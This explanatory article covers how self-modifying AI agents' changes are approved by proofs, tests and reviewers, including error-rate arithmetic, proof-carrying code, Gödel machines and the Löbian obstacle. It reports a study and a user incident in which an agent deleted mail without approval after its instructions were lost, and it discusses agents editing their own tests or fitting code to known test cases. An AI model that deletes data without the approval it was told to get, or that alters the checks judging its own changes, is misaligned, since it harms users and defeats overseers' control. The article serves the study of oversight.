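# Proof, tests and human review as approval steps for changes an AI system makes to itself

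## What it means to gate a system's changes to itself

An AI agent combines a language model with software that sends the model instructions, runs the tools the model calls, and records what happened for use in later steps. Nearly all of this software is text and code, which language models can write, so an agent can draft new versions of parts of itself. A gate is the step that determines whether a new version takes effect. It may be a program that checks a mathematical proof about the new code, an automated test suite, or a human or machine reviewer that reads the change.

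*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code only after proving the rewrite useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that edits its own codebase and uses coding tests instead of a proof. In 2026, the question of how to approve such changes applies to a commercial product. Claude writes about 90 percent of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026).

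### What can change

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) describes a deployed agent as having four parts. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets. The system prompt is the standing instructions for how the model should behave. Tool definitions specify which operations the model can call and with what arguments, and skills are stored procedures for recurring tasks. A fifth part, usually called the harness, is the code that runs the model in a loop and controls what it reads.

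A small change to any of these can have wide effects. In Wang and Qi's running example, an airline's agent cancels bookings without asking the customer. The platform that hosts the agent detects this in its logs and adds one line to the system prompt, "confirm before any cancellation". That line then affects every conversation in which someone wants to cancel.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parts of an agent that can change into three layers by depth. Memory, skills, tools and context form the surface layer, the harness and workflow the middle layer, and the weights the deepest. The deeper a change goes, the more decisions it can influence, and the harder it is to undo the change or trace an effect back to it. Of the 108 methods surveyed, 51 mainly change the surface layer, 43 the middle layer and 14 the weights.

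They also distinguish a self-change, which has to stay in the agent and shape its later work, from a change to something else, such as a coding agent's repair of a customer's program. The two need different evidence for approval. Passing tests show that a repair works on the cases tested, but if the agent also stores a general debugging rule drawn from the repair, those tests provide very little evidence about the rule.

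### One round, step by step

The proposer is the system, or the part of it, that writes the change. The incumbent is the version now running, and the candidate is the changed version that might replace it.

A round starts with the proposer reading records of past work, finding a weakness and drafting a change. The system then freezes the candidate by storing an exact copy that nobody edits. Otherwise, the system could install a different version from the one the evidence covers. Evidence is then gathered, which may be a proof, test results, a reviewer's comments or a mixture. If the evidence comes from running both versions, the comparison has to be fair. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a different survey from the one by Zhou and colleagues with the same short title, describes the usual practice of running candidate and parent with the same random seeds and budgets, so that neither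 wins by chance or by using more resources.

Then the gate decides. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, write the whole update as a single rule. Let $\Theta_{t-1}$ be the incumbent before round $t$, $\widetilde{\Theta}_t$ the candidate, and $A_t$ the gate's decision, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject:

$$\Theta_t = \begin{cases} \widetilde{\Theta}_t & \text{if } A_t = 1 \\ \Theta_{t-1} & \text{if } A_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

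If the gate rejects a change, the current system keeps running. A gate can also combine several conditions. *MetaVideoAgent* (2026) describes an agent for long videos that revises its own modules. Each candidate must pass engineering checks, then a small trial, then a full comparison with the current agent. The first two stages can only reject a candidate, and the full comparison decides whether it replaces the current agent.

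The evidence for a change may never arrive, because a test machine crashes or nobody has established that the checker works. On Wang and Qi's platform, nothing goes live when the evaluation fails to run. The platform also records a third outcome, refusal, when it has no sound basis for deciding on its own and a person must look. A refusal affects the running system the same way as a rejection, but the log shows a person what is waiting and why.

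### How this differs from ordinary code approval

Software teams have gated changes for decades. A programmer submits a pull request, a packaged code change that needs approval before it joins the main code. Tests run and a colleague reads the change before it is accepted or rejected. If the colleague misses a mistake in a change to a billing program, some customers get wrong bills, but the programmer who writes the next change is as competent as before, because the billing program had no part in writing it.

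In a self-changing agent, the accepted version writes the next proposal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this formally. Each action in the model combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of policy, the rule for picking actions, for the next step. The new policy then picks the next action, which again includes a choice of policy. The model deliberately exaggerates by letting the agent make any modification at any time, but the same structure applies to systems with a gate. If the gate approves a version with a mistake in it, that version writes the next proposal.

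Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better on coding tests will also be better at editing its own code, so improvements lead to further improvements. A fault in an accepted version can also carry over into later changes. If a change damages how the agent reads its own failure logs, it bases its next proposals on a wrong diagnosis, and the gate receives worse candidates than before.

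The accepted version may also write the next tests. An agent that maintains its own codebase will often find the test files there, and adding tests is a normal part of good programming. But then the candidate's author helps produce the evidence used to judge it. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) prints a self-modification prompt that tells the agent not to modify tests or evaluation code. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) makes it a fixed property of the gate that the improving system cannot edit its own acceptance criteria. The second arrangement is much stronger, because an instruction in a prompt works only as long as the model follows it.

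### The gate as a function, and its two errors

A gate is a function that takes a change and the evidence about it and returns accept or reject. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) write it as $V(p,q) \in \{0,1\}$, where $p$ is the current agent and $q$ the proposed one, and require that it always finish with an answer. Listing the evidence $e$ as a separate input, $V(p,q,e)$, helps because the same change can pass with one set of tests and fail with another.

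Such a function can let through a change it should have stopped (a false acceptance) or stop a change it should have let through (a false rejection). The false acceptance rate is the share of bad proposals that pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of good proposals that fail.

Counting a gate's errors requires a definition of a bad change. Moser and colleagues count every candidate that is not strictly better than the incumbent as bad. Gao and colleagues count a candidate as bad only if its true average score is below the incumbent's by at least a chosen margin. If candidates are scored on speed, for example, accepting code that is cleaner but equally fast is an error under the first definition but not the second.

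A gate can easily avoid either false acceptances or false rejections alone. For example, a gate that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can avoid both errors for programs in general. If a perfect gate existed, somebody could write a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the answer is accept and well if the answer is reject, so either answer would be wrong. The theorem covers arbitrary programs running for unlimited time, and most real proposals look nothing like that candidate. The same paper shows that a gate can avoid both errors when it evaluates a finite list of proposals using a score it can compute in bounded time. But that score then defines what counts as an error, and it may differ from what people wanted.

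Beyond the rule that produces it, a verdict also depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the verdict to mean anything. For a test suite, this includes the tests, the program that runs them, the machine underneath, and the step that installs the candidate, which must install the same copy that the gate examined. Faults in the trusted base can go unnoticed. When Wang and Qi checked a model-based gate on their own platform, they found that three technical settings it relied on had never taken effect, although the gate had kept returning scores.

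### What the error rates imply

If a gate accepts 5% of bad proposals and rejects 10% of good ones, then out of 1,000 proposals, half of them bad, it will accept 25 bad ones and reject 50 good ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good proposals | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Bad proposals | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 475 | 525 | 1,000 |

The gate accepts 475 changes, of which 25 (5.3%) are bad. That share is close to the 5% false acceptance rate only because half the proposals were bad. If 900 of the 1,000 proposals were bad, the same gate would accept 45 bad changes and 90 good ones, so a third of the accepted changes would be bad.

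*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general formula. If $g$ is the share of good proposals, $a$ the false acceptance rate and $r$ the false rejection rate, then the share of accepted changes that are good is

$$\frac{g(1-r)}{g(1-r) + (1-g)a}.$$

The gate's approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by $(1-r)/a$, which here is 0.90/0.05 = 18. Even odds become 18 to 1, but odds of 1 to 9 become only 2 to 1. The proposer's quality therefore matters as much as the gate's, and it can change. If an agent uses up its easy improvements first, good proposals get rarer, and a growing share of the approved changes will be bad even if the gate's error rates stay the same.

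Measured rates can be worse than those in the example. Wang and Qi tested a language model as a judge on 80 records of an agent's work, and it passed 10% of the failures and rejected 21% of the successes. The judge was assessing finished tasks rather than proposed changes, but if the same rates held for changes and half the proposals were bad, about 11% of the accepted ones would be bad. Gao and colleagues directly measured the share of bad changes among those accepted by a very simple gate, which accepts any candidate that scores higher on a validation sample. They ran it for 30 rounds, with five repeats in each of six settings, and on average 45.59% of the accepted updates were not improvements. A small sample can favour a worse candidate by chance, and reusing the same examples every round makes this problem worse.

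If each bad proposal has a 5% chance of passing the gate and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 bad proposals passes is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%. The chance is already above one half after 14 bad proposals. Keeping it to 5% over all 100 would require a false acceptance rate of about 0.05%, about one hundredth of the original rate.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Wang and Qi's judge did not satisfy it: all four of its false acceptances came from one task, repeated across trials. In the extreme case, all 100 bad proposals share one fault, which the gate either catches or misses. The chance that at least one passes then falls back to 5%, but if one passes, they all do. The expected number of false acceptances is still five, the same as under independence.

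### An example: trimming the working memory

An agent might keep its conversation as a list of messages and send the list to the model at every step. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a routine trims old messages when the list grows too long. The first message holds the user's standing instructions, such as that the agent must ask before deleting anything.

The current routine removes the oldest message other than the first, measures the whole list again, and repeats until the list fits. This makes it slow on long conversations. The agent proposes a faster version that starts at the newest message, adds up lengths going backwards, and cuts the list where the total reaches the limit. It needs only one pass, its output always fits, and the messages stay in order. Both versions return the same list when a conversation fits within the limit. However, the new code does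 not reserve room for the first message, which contains the user's instructions, so in a longer conversation it can drop them along with other old messages.

The example is made up, but each of its parts has a real counterpart. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a small coding agent whose trimming routine removes the oldest turns first but always keeps the system's opening block. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes the failure of a simpler method, keeping only the latest turns, as predictable because it discards constraints from early in the session. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put standing instructions at the start of long conversations and then kept only the five latest turns, and almost none of the instructions survived.

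They also tested what an agent does after such a loss, this time replacing the old messages with a model-written summary. They instructed the agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before its history was shortened. Afterwards, it deleted mail without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Summer Yue, who uses the agent OpenClaw, reported the same thing happening to her real inbox in February 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced.

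The agent in the example, unlike in these two cases, has rewritten its own trimming code, and the new routine must pass a gate before the agent can use it. A proof, a test suite and a reviewer each reveal a different part of the routine's fault.

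## Formal proof as the approval step

A proof gate accepts a change only if a mathematical proof shows that the new code meets a written requirement. A test checks the code on one input, while a proof covers every input the requirement allows. *seL4*, a paper first published in 2009 on verifying an operating-system kernel, illustrates the difference with a single line of C. The line divides x by y if x is smaller than y, and y by x otherwise. Tests with x = 4, y = 2 and x = 8, y = 16 run both branches without failing, but the code divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1.

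### How a proof gate reaches a verdict

A formal proof starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the changed code must do. The specification below is for the trimming routine from the previous section and is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. `Total` adds up the sizes of the messages in a list.

```
method Trim(m: seq<Message>, limit: nat) returns (r: seq<Message>)
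  requires |m| > 0 && m[0].size <= limit
  ensures Total(r) <= limit
  ensures exists k :: 1 <= k <= |m|
            && r == [m[0]] + m[k..]
            && (k == 1 || m[0].size + Total(m[k-1..]) > limit)
```

The `requires` line lets the routine assume that there is at least one message and that the first one fits within the limit by itself. The `ensures` lines give the conditions that the result `r` must meet. It must fit within the limit, and it must consist of the first message followed by an unbroken run of the newest ones (`m[k..]` means everything from position `k` to the end, counting from zero). There must also be no room for the next older message. Without this last condition, a routine that kept only the first message would pass.

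A program then derives proof obligations from the code and the specification. These are logical statements that must all be true for the code to meet the specification. Because a loop can run any number of times, the author also supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every iteration.

Take a corrected version of the agent's fast routine. It keeps a running total $t$, which starts at the size of the first message, and walks backwards from the newest message, adding each one that still fits. With $n$ messages of sizes $s_0, \dots, s_{n-1}$, a limit $L$, and $k$ as the position of the oldest message added so far ($k = n$ before it has added any), the invariant is

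$$t = s_0 + \sum_{i=k}^{n-1} s_i \quad \text{and} \quad t \le L.$$

This gives four obligations:

- The invariant holds at the start. The sum is empty, so $t = s_0$, and the `requires` line guarantees $s_0 \le L$.
- Each turn preserves it. The routine adds message $k-1$ only if $t + s_{k-1} \le L$, and the new total is again $s_0$ plus the sum from the new position.
- When the loop stops, the `ensures` lines hold. It stops either at $k = 1$, with every message kept, or because the next message would not fit.
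- The loop does stop, because $k$ falls by one each turn and never goes below 1.

None of these steps depends on a particular conversation, so the result holds for any number of messages, any sizes and any limit that meet the `requires` line.

The version the agent proposed starts its total at zero and returns `m[k..]`, treating the first message like any other. Its output always fits, so it meets the first `ensures` line. The second line requires the output to begin with the first message. The routine drops that message whenever the conversation is too long, so no proof exists. With three messages of size 40 and a limit of 100, it returns the second and third messages when it should return the first and third. A test on those three messages would still pass if it checked only that the output fits and keeps the messages in order.

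The proof can come from a person, a language model or a solver, which is a program that searches for proofs. The last component is the checker, which confirms that every step of the finished proof follows from the rules of logic. This check is mechanical, even when the proof was very hard to find.

### Why the gate need not trust the proof's author

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, introduced this arrangement as proof-carrying code. They wanted an operating-system kernel to run small programs from untrusted applications at full speed, without monitoring them as they ran. The kernel publishes a safety policy with three parts: a procedure for deriving a proof obligation from machine code, the axioms a proof may use, and a description of how the kernel will call the program. The application sends its code together with a proof. The kernel rederives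 the obligation from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes exactly that obligation.

If somebody alters the code and keeps the old proof, the kernel derives a different obligation, which the proof probably no longer matches. If somebody alters the proof, the checker finds an invalid step or a proof of something else. If somebody changes both, the kernel accepts them only if the new proof is valid for the new code, in which case the new code also obeys the policy. The check therefore doesn't depend on who wrote the code or the proof. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* describes the same scheme for any host system that runs programs from an untrusted source. A language model that writes both a candidate and its proof is also an untrusted source, and if it makes a mistake in the proof, the gate rejects the change.

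Necula and Lee tried the scheme on four packet filters, programs of 8 to 47 machine instructions that select which network packets an application receives. Their prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. The kernel checked each proof in about 1 to 3 milliseconds, using about five pages of C code. Because the kernel no longer had to check every memory access at run time, the filters ran about ten times as fast as the standard interpreted ones. The policy covered only memory access and termination, so a filter that met it would have passed even if it selected the wrong packets.

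The approval step still requires trust in the policy, the program that derives the proof obligations, and the checker. The checker can be very small. According to *seL4*, anyone who doubted the checker in the prover used for that kernel could write an independent one in a few hundred lines of code.

### Explicit proofs and solver-backed annotations

Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs, follows this design closely. A human or machine produces an explicit proof, usually with the help of small programs called tactics that fill in routine steps. The kernel, which is the small core of the proof checker, then checks the result. Bugs in tactics don't make the verdict less reliable, because the kernel checks whatever the tactics produce.

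Dafny requires less writing. The programmer adds annotations such as the loop invariant above, and a solver tries to prove the resulting obligations automatically. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) groups Dafny with F\* and Verus, which adds annotations to Rust. The author of the trimming routine would write the invariant as two lines of Dafny and leave the arithmetic to the solver. A Lean proof would also have to cover the arithmetic, although tactics can do much of it.

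Dafny's convenience enlarges the trusted base, because its verdict depends on the solver and on the translation from code to formulas, both far larger than Lean's kernel. A solver may also fail to prove a true statement, and the author then has to guess which additional fact would help. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post comparing six verified systems, estimates that solver-backed tools reduce proof effort by roughly a factor of five. It does not claim that this estimate is predictive, because the sample is so small, and it adds that such tools can handle only much simpler specifications.

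Both languages let an author mark a statement as true without proof, which is useful while a proof is unfinished. A gate has to reject any submission that still contains such marks and confirm that the proposer has not changed the specification. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both before and after running the verifier, by comparing the `requires` and `ensures` clauses with the originals and searching for shortcuts that skip proof. Once the code verifies, a language model checks for subtler problems, such as a redefined term that makes a requirement trivially true. The model can only reject candidates, so it cannot approve code that fails to verify, but it can miss a redefinition that the verifier accepts.

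### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Meets this specification" is usually such a property, and so is "behaves exactly like the incumbent". The theorem is closely related to the result by Moser and colleagues that no gate can avoid both kinds of error for programs in general.

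A proof gate avoids that problem by checking only whether the submitted text is a valid proof about the candidate, which a checker can always determine in finite time. The gate rejects any candidate submitted without a valid proof, even if the candidate is correct. The errors that the theorem makes unavoidable are therefore all false rejections.

In the previous section's example, where 900 of 1,000 proposals were bad, a third of the accepted changes were bad. If a proof gate receives the same proposals and the proposer proves only 40 of the 100 good ones, the gate accepts only those 40. As long as the trusted base is sound, the gate accepts no bad changes, however poor the proposer is. "Good" here means only that a change meets the specification, which may itself be wrong.

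A drawback of requiring proof is that a failed attempt is hard to interpret. The code may be wrong, or it may be right and the proposer could not find a proof. The proposer can often respond by writing simpler code that is easier to prove correct, but that code may be slower.

### The incumbent as the specification

Writing the specification is often the hardest part, but a system that changes itself already has a running version of its code. The gate can treat the incumbent $f$ as the specification and require, for the candidate $f'$, a proof that

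$$\forall x,\; f(x) = f'(x),$$

together with a measurement showing that $f'$ is faster. For the trimming routine, this would have made the Dafny specification unnecessary. The incumbent already returns exactly the list that the specification describes, so the agent's faulty version fails the equality on the same three messages. Nobody has to remember in advance that the first message matters.

In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (October 2026), Ye, Ghai and colleagues tested how well current agents can do this. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote everything in Lean, where the same definition can be both run and reasoned about. The agent had to submit a faster function together with a proof that it equals the original. The gate inserted each submission into a fresh copy of the project, confirmed that all existing code was unchanged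 byte for byte, and allowed the proof to use only three of Lean's standard axioms.

In the first experiment, the agent received 189 standalone functions from the Verina benchmark, which were written for correctness rather than speed. It found faster, proved versions of 156 of them (82.5%), including 21 on a second attempt at the 54 functions it had failed to improve on the first. Across all 189 functions, the geometric mean speedup was 1.85 times, but the median was only 1.12 times because a few very large gains raised the mean. The largest gain, more than 128,000 times, came from replacing a loop that adds up numbers with a closed formula. Only 38 functions became more than twice as fast.

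One function finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the longest series of rising numbers left after deleting some of the entries. The original tries both keeping and skipping each number, which takes about $2^n$ steps on an increasing list of length $n$. The agent's version fills in a table instead, needs on the order of $n^2$ steps, and ran more than 4,000 times as fast. Proving it equal to the original was harder than writing it, because the two versions organise the work differently. The agent had to find a lemma, an intermediate result, that links every table lookup to the original recursion for any remaining part of the list and any preceding number.

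The second experiment used whole applications. Since few real programs exist in Lean, Ye and colleagues first built a system that translates C, C++, Go and Rust programs into it. The agent chose which functions to improve in 17 translated programs and produced 92 proved rewrites. All of them were faster than the functions they replaced, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.86 times. The applications ran faster in 47 of 51 usage scenarios, but their geometric mean speedup was only 1.12 times because they spent most of their running time in code the agent had not rewritten.

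These results support the method better than they support using it on existing software today. The optimised Lean programs still took almost seven times as long as the original C, C++, Go or Rust programs. The proofs also cover only the step from the Lean translation to each rewrite, while the step from the original program to the translation is checked only by tests. Across the 40 programs translated, the Lean versions passed 87.7% of the tests that the originals passed. An agent whose code already runs in Lean would avoid both problems, but other agents would need a translation they can trust.

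A proof of equality is also only part of what is needed to approve a speed improvement, because the speedup itself has to be measured. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which timing 500 pairs of identical programs gave an average apparent speedup of 1.12 times, as large as the median gain on the 189 functions. They guarded against such noise by running nine paired trials in alternating order. An approval step that timed each version only once would often accept changes that bring no speedup.

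The proof does bring one advantage for measuring speed. When tests decide correctness, showing them to the proposer is risky, because it can write code that handles just those cases. An equality proof removes this risk, so the gate can tell the proposer which inputs matter in practice. The proposer can then write a version $g$ that is correct only when some condition $P$ holds, and combine it with the incumbent:

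$$h(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } P(x) \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A proof that $f$ and $g$ agree whenever $P$ holds is enough to show that $h$ equals $f$ everywhere. Even the agent's faulty trimming routine could pass in this form, with "the conversation fits within the limit" as the condition. Long conversations would then go to the old routine, so the change would be safe but would bring no speedup where the agent wanted one.

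This kind of gate does not work for many changes. The study excluded functions that read files, use the network or call code outside Lean, and an agent's harness does these things constantly. Ye and colleagues suggest modelling such operations as requests and responses, which would turn the surrounding code into an ordinary function, but they have not yet done so. More fundamentally, an equality gate rejects every change meant to alter behaviour, including bug fixes. It would reject the airline agent's new instruction to confirm before any cancellation.

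### What a proof costs

seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system), is the usual reference point for how much work a proof by hand takes. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Designing, writing and testing it took about 30 person-months. The proof that the C code follows its specification took about 20 person-years and came to 200,000 lines.

*Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* points out that both proof figures overstate the effort this one proof took. People wrote 165,000 of the 200,000 lines, and a program generated the rest. About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, which leaves 11 for the kernel itself. The seL4 team expected a similar kernel to need 6 person-years with the same methods.

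In the last stage of the work, which compared the C code with a detailed design, the team found 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automated code analysis had found only 16 of them. However, the finished proof assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code are correct.

For a system that keeps changing, the cost of proving it again matters more than the cost of the first proof. The *seL4* paper describes what several kinds of change required:

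| Change to the kernel | Effort to repair the proof |
|---|---|
| Local optimisation with the same visible behaviour | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| New system call combining existing ones (one day to write) | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Faster replies between programs (under 5% of the code) | About 1 person-year |

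The last change involved few lines of code but broke invariants the rest of the kernel relied on, so the team had to revise arguments throughout the proof. The size of a change is therefore a poor predictor of how much proof work it will require.

The specification gives a better guide. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* cites a 2015 study by Matichuk and colleagues, which found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves. If that holds, dividing a system with specification size $S$ into $k$ independent parts reduces the total from $S^2$ to

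$$k \left(\frac{S}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{S^2}{k},$$

so ten equal parts would need a tenth of the proof. The calculation ignores the work of showing that the parts fit together, and it does not help where everything depends on everything else, as in seL4. The trimming routine is cheap to prove because its specification mentions only a list and a limit. A requirement that the agent never deletes mail without approval would involve the whole harness, and the behaviour of the model as well.

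Language models have greatly reduced the human labour of writing proofs for small programs. DafnyBench consists of 782 Dafny programs stripped of their invariants and other proof hints, and a model has to restore enough of them for the verifier to succeed. AxDafny, a system by Breen and colleagues, returns the verifier's error messages to the model and lets it try again, up to 20 times. In June 2026 it solved 725 of the programs (92.7%) with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had solved 68.5% with a single attempt. Most of the improvement came within the first five rounds.

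Success rates fall when the model has to write the program as well as the proof. Breen and colleagues translated 250 competition problems into Dafny specifications. AxDafny produced verified programs for 56.4% of them, and for 28% of the hard ones. The researchers compiled the verified solutions to the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the problems' original tests on them. Only 38 of the 127 programs passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications set no limits on time or memory, and slow code is often easier to prove correct. Dafny's translation into Python also accounts for some of the slowness.

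Yao found even higher success rates on a set of 423 specifications in Lean, where GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% with up to 50 model calls for each. With that many calls, an approval step could reasonably require proofs for small functions routinely. Yao concludes that the field needs harder benchmarks drawn from modern code, which is fair given that a model has solved nearly all of this one.

Evidence on larger programs consists mostly of individual successes. Ye and colleagues list a verified compiler and a verified data-compression library among the software that agents have built in Lean. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, from April 2025, says there is almost no chance that solver-backed tools will soon verify anything as complex as seL4. The Lean projects use explicit proofs instead, so they do not refute this, but they weaken the assumption that explicit proofs must take years of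 expert labour.

### Proving again after every change

Amazon's s2n, a library that encrypts network connections, is an example of formal proof working as an approval step in a commercial product under continuous development. *Formal Methods at Scale*, by Dodds, Launchbury and Magill, describes how the company Galois proved parts of s2n's cryptographic code correct and connected the proofs to Amazon's automated build process. The proofs run again whenever the code changes, and a change cannot enter production if a proof fails.

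This would be impractical if every edit required a new proof by hand. In s2n, a solver does most of the proving. The specification describes what each function must compute and how its data is laid out in memory, so a programmer can usually rewrite a function's body without changing the specification, and the solver finds a new proof for the new code. Changes to a function's arguments require manual work, but in one year of development people had to update the proof only three times.

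Some of the proofs cover only selected message sizes, because it would take too long to check, on each change, every size the encryption standard allows. For each selected size, the proof covers every possible message, which is far more than tests could cover.

Dodds and colleagues write that cryptographic code suits formal proof because it is short, has a clear published specification, rarely changes, and causes serious harm when it fails. An agent's own code usually lacks a published specification and changes often. Dodds and colleagues add that a shortage of people who can design and repair proofs limits wider use, since most engineers cannot fix a proof that their change has broken. When an AI system proposes a change to its own code, the approval step can leave that repair to the system. If it cannot repair the proof, the current version keeps running.

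## Proving changes to the prover itself

An agent that must prove each change to itself before adopting it contains code that searches for proofs and code that checks them. A better version of either would help with every later change, so the agent has good reason to propose one. Approving it is harder than approving a change to the agent's other code, because the agent will use the new version to find or check all later proofs.

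### How a Gödel machine changes itself

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, can rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that searches for proofs. It runs two routines side by side. One interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm. The other looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it is worthwhile.

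The proofs start from axioms, which the machine's designer supplies:

- Hardware axioms state how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one step to the next.
- Software axioms give the full text of the initial program. A program can contain its own description for the same reason that a program can print itself.
- Environment axioms restrict how inputs may depend on earlier outputs. They may say only that the environment follows some unknown probability distribution from a known set.
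- Reward axioms set the value of inputs and the cost of computation. One of Schmidhuber's examples adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1.

The designer also supplies the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability, and a utility function that defines the goal. A typical choice is the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right]$$

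Here $s$ is the whole state of the machine, including its program, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ is the current time, $T$ is the end of the machine's life, and $\mu$ is the distribution that governs the environment.

The proof searcher tries small programs that write proofs. In round $i$ it runs every such program $w$ whose assigned probability $P(w)$ is at least $2^{-i}$, for at most $2^i P(w)$ steps. Shorter programs have higher probabilities, so they get more time, and each program's limit doubles every round. The programs can extend a proof only through built-in instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so they cannot add an invalid step.

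The search succeeds when it produces a replacement program and a proof of the target theorem:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (b = 1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (b = 0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

If the bit $b$ is 1 at time $t_1$, the replacement takes control, and if it is 0, the current program keeps running. The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time.

Carrying on includes searching for other replacements, so the right-hand side already includes the value of every better program the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows almost directly. If the machine switches, switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. He uses the same reasoning to answer the worry that a good first rewrite could lead to a destructive second one. Utility covers the rest of the machine's life, so a proof that the first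 rewrite is useful must account for all the later rewrites it makes possible.

"Globally optimal" here means that switching to the replacement is better than what this searcher, working from these axioms, would otherwise do. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the replacement is the best possible program, or that the machine will ever find one. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, and that for some environments and utility functions it can never prove any.

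The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, which is not enough to support conclusions about a real machine, because consistent axioms can still be false. If the hardware axioms omit a fault in the memory, the machine may make a harmful switch on the basis of a valid proof.

Later systems named after the Gödel machine have dropped the proof requirement. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, describes one such system as an approximation of the original. They found that an agent's score on coding benchmarks can differ from its potential to produce better successors, and they proposed estimating that potential from the agent's line of descendants. The original machine's target theorem already accounts for this potential because it counts future rewrites, but that helps only a machine that can prove the theorem.

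### Where the argument for a successor breaks down

A useful successor will often do things its predecessor could not have worked out. Fallenstein and Soares argue that a self-improving agent must therefore reason about its successors abstractly, since an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. They call this the Vingean principle. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), their paper *Vingean Reflection* reviews agents that do such reasoning with formal proofs.

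Suppose that the incumbent and the candidate both use the same theory $T$, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference. Write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". The natural argument for approving the candidate goes as follows:

1. The incumbent adopts the candidate only if $T$ proves that the candidate's actions will all be safe.
2. The candidate's code lets it take an action $a$ only after it has found a proof in $T$ that $a$ is safe.
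3. The incumbent cannot list the candidate's future actions, so it needs one argument that covers them all.
4. By reading the code, the incumbent can prove that if the candidate takes action $a$, then $\Box(a \text{ is safe})$.
5. To conclude that $a$ is safe, it needs the inference $\Box(a \text{ is safe}) \rightarrow (a \text{ is safe})$.

The last step looks harmless, because the incumbent relies on proofs in $T$ all the time. But Löb's theorem, from 1955, says that

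$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P,$$

where $T \vdash P$ again means that $T$ proves $P$. It applies to any theory whose axioms a program can list and which has enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. The incumbent can therefore justify step 5 only for actions that $T$ already proves safe. It has no general rule for actions it hasn't considered, and step 3 requires one.

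The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$, and form a new theory by adding "not $P$" to $T$ as an axiom. The new theory proves that $T$ does not prove $P$, since otherwise $P$ would be true, contradicting the new axiom. If $T$ does not prove $P$, then adding "not $P$" to $T$ causes no contradiction. So the new theory proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's result, is inconsistent. This means that "not $P$" contradicts $T$, so $T$ proves $P$.

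An agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about one proposed solution to this problem, states that mathematical systems can prove the soundness only of weaker systems. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and build each $T_{k+1}$ by adding to $T_k$ the rule that whatever $T_k$ proves is true. An agent that reasons in $T_3$ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in $T_2$, which can approve one that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses $T_0$. That last agent cannot approve any successor this way. Starting from $T_{100}$ allows a hundred replacements, but each one still leaves the agent with a weaker theory.

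Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that avoids this. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), they define tiling agents as ones that will approve building agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward formal version runs into the difficulty above, which they named the Löbian obstacle.

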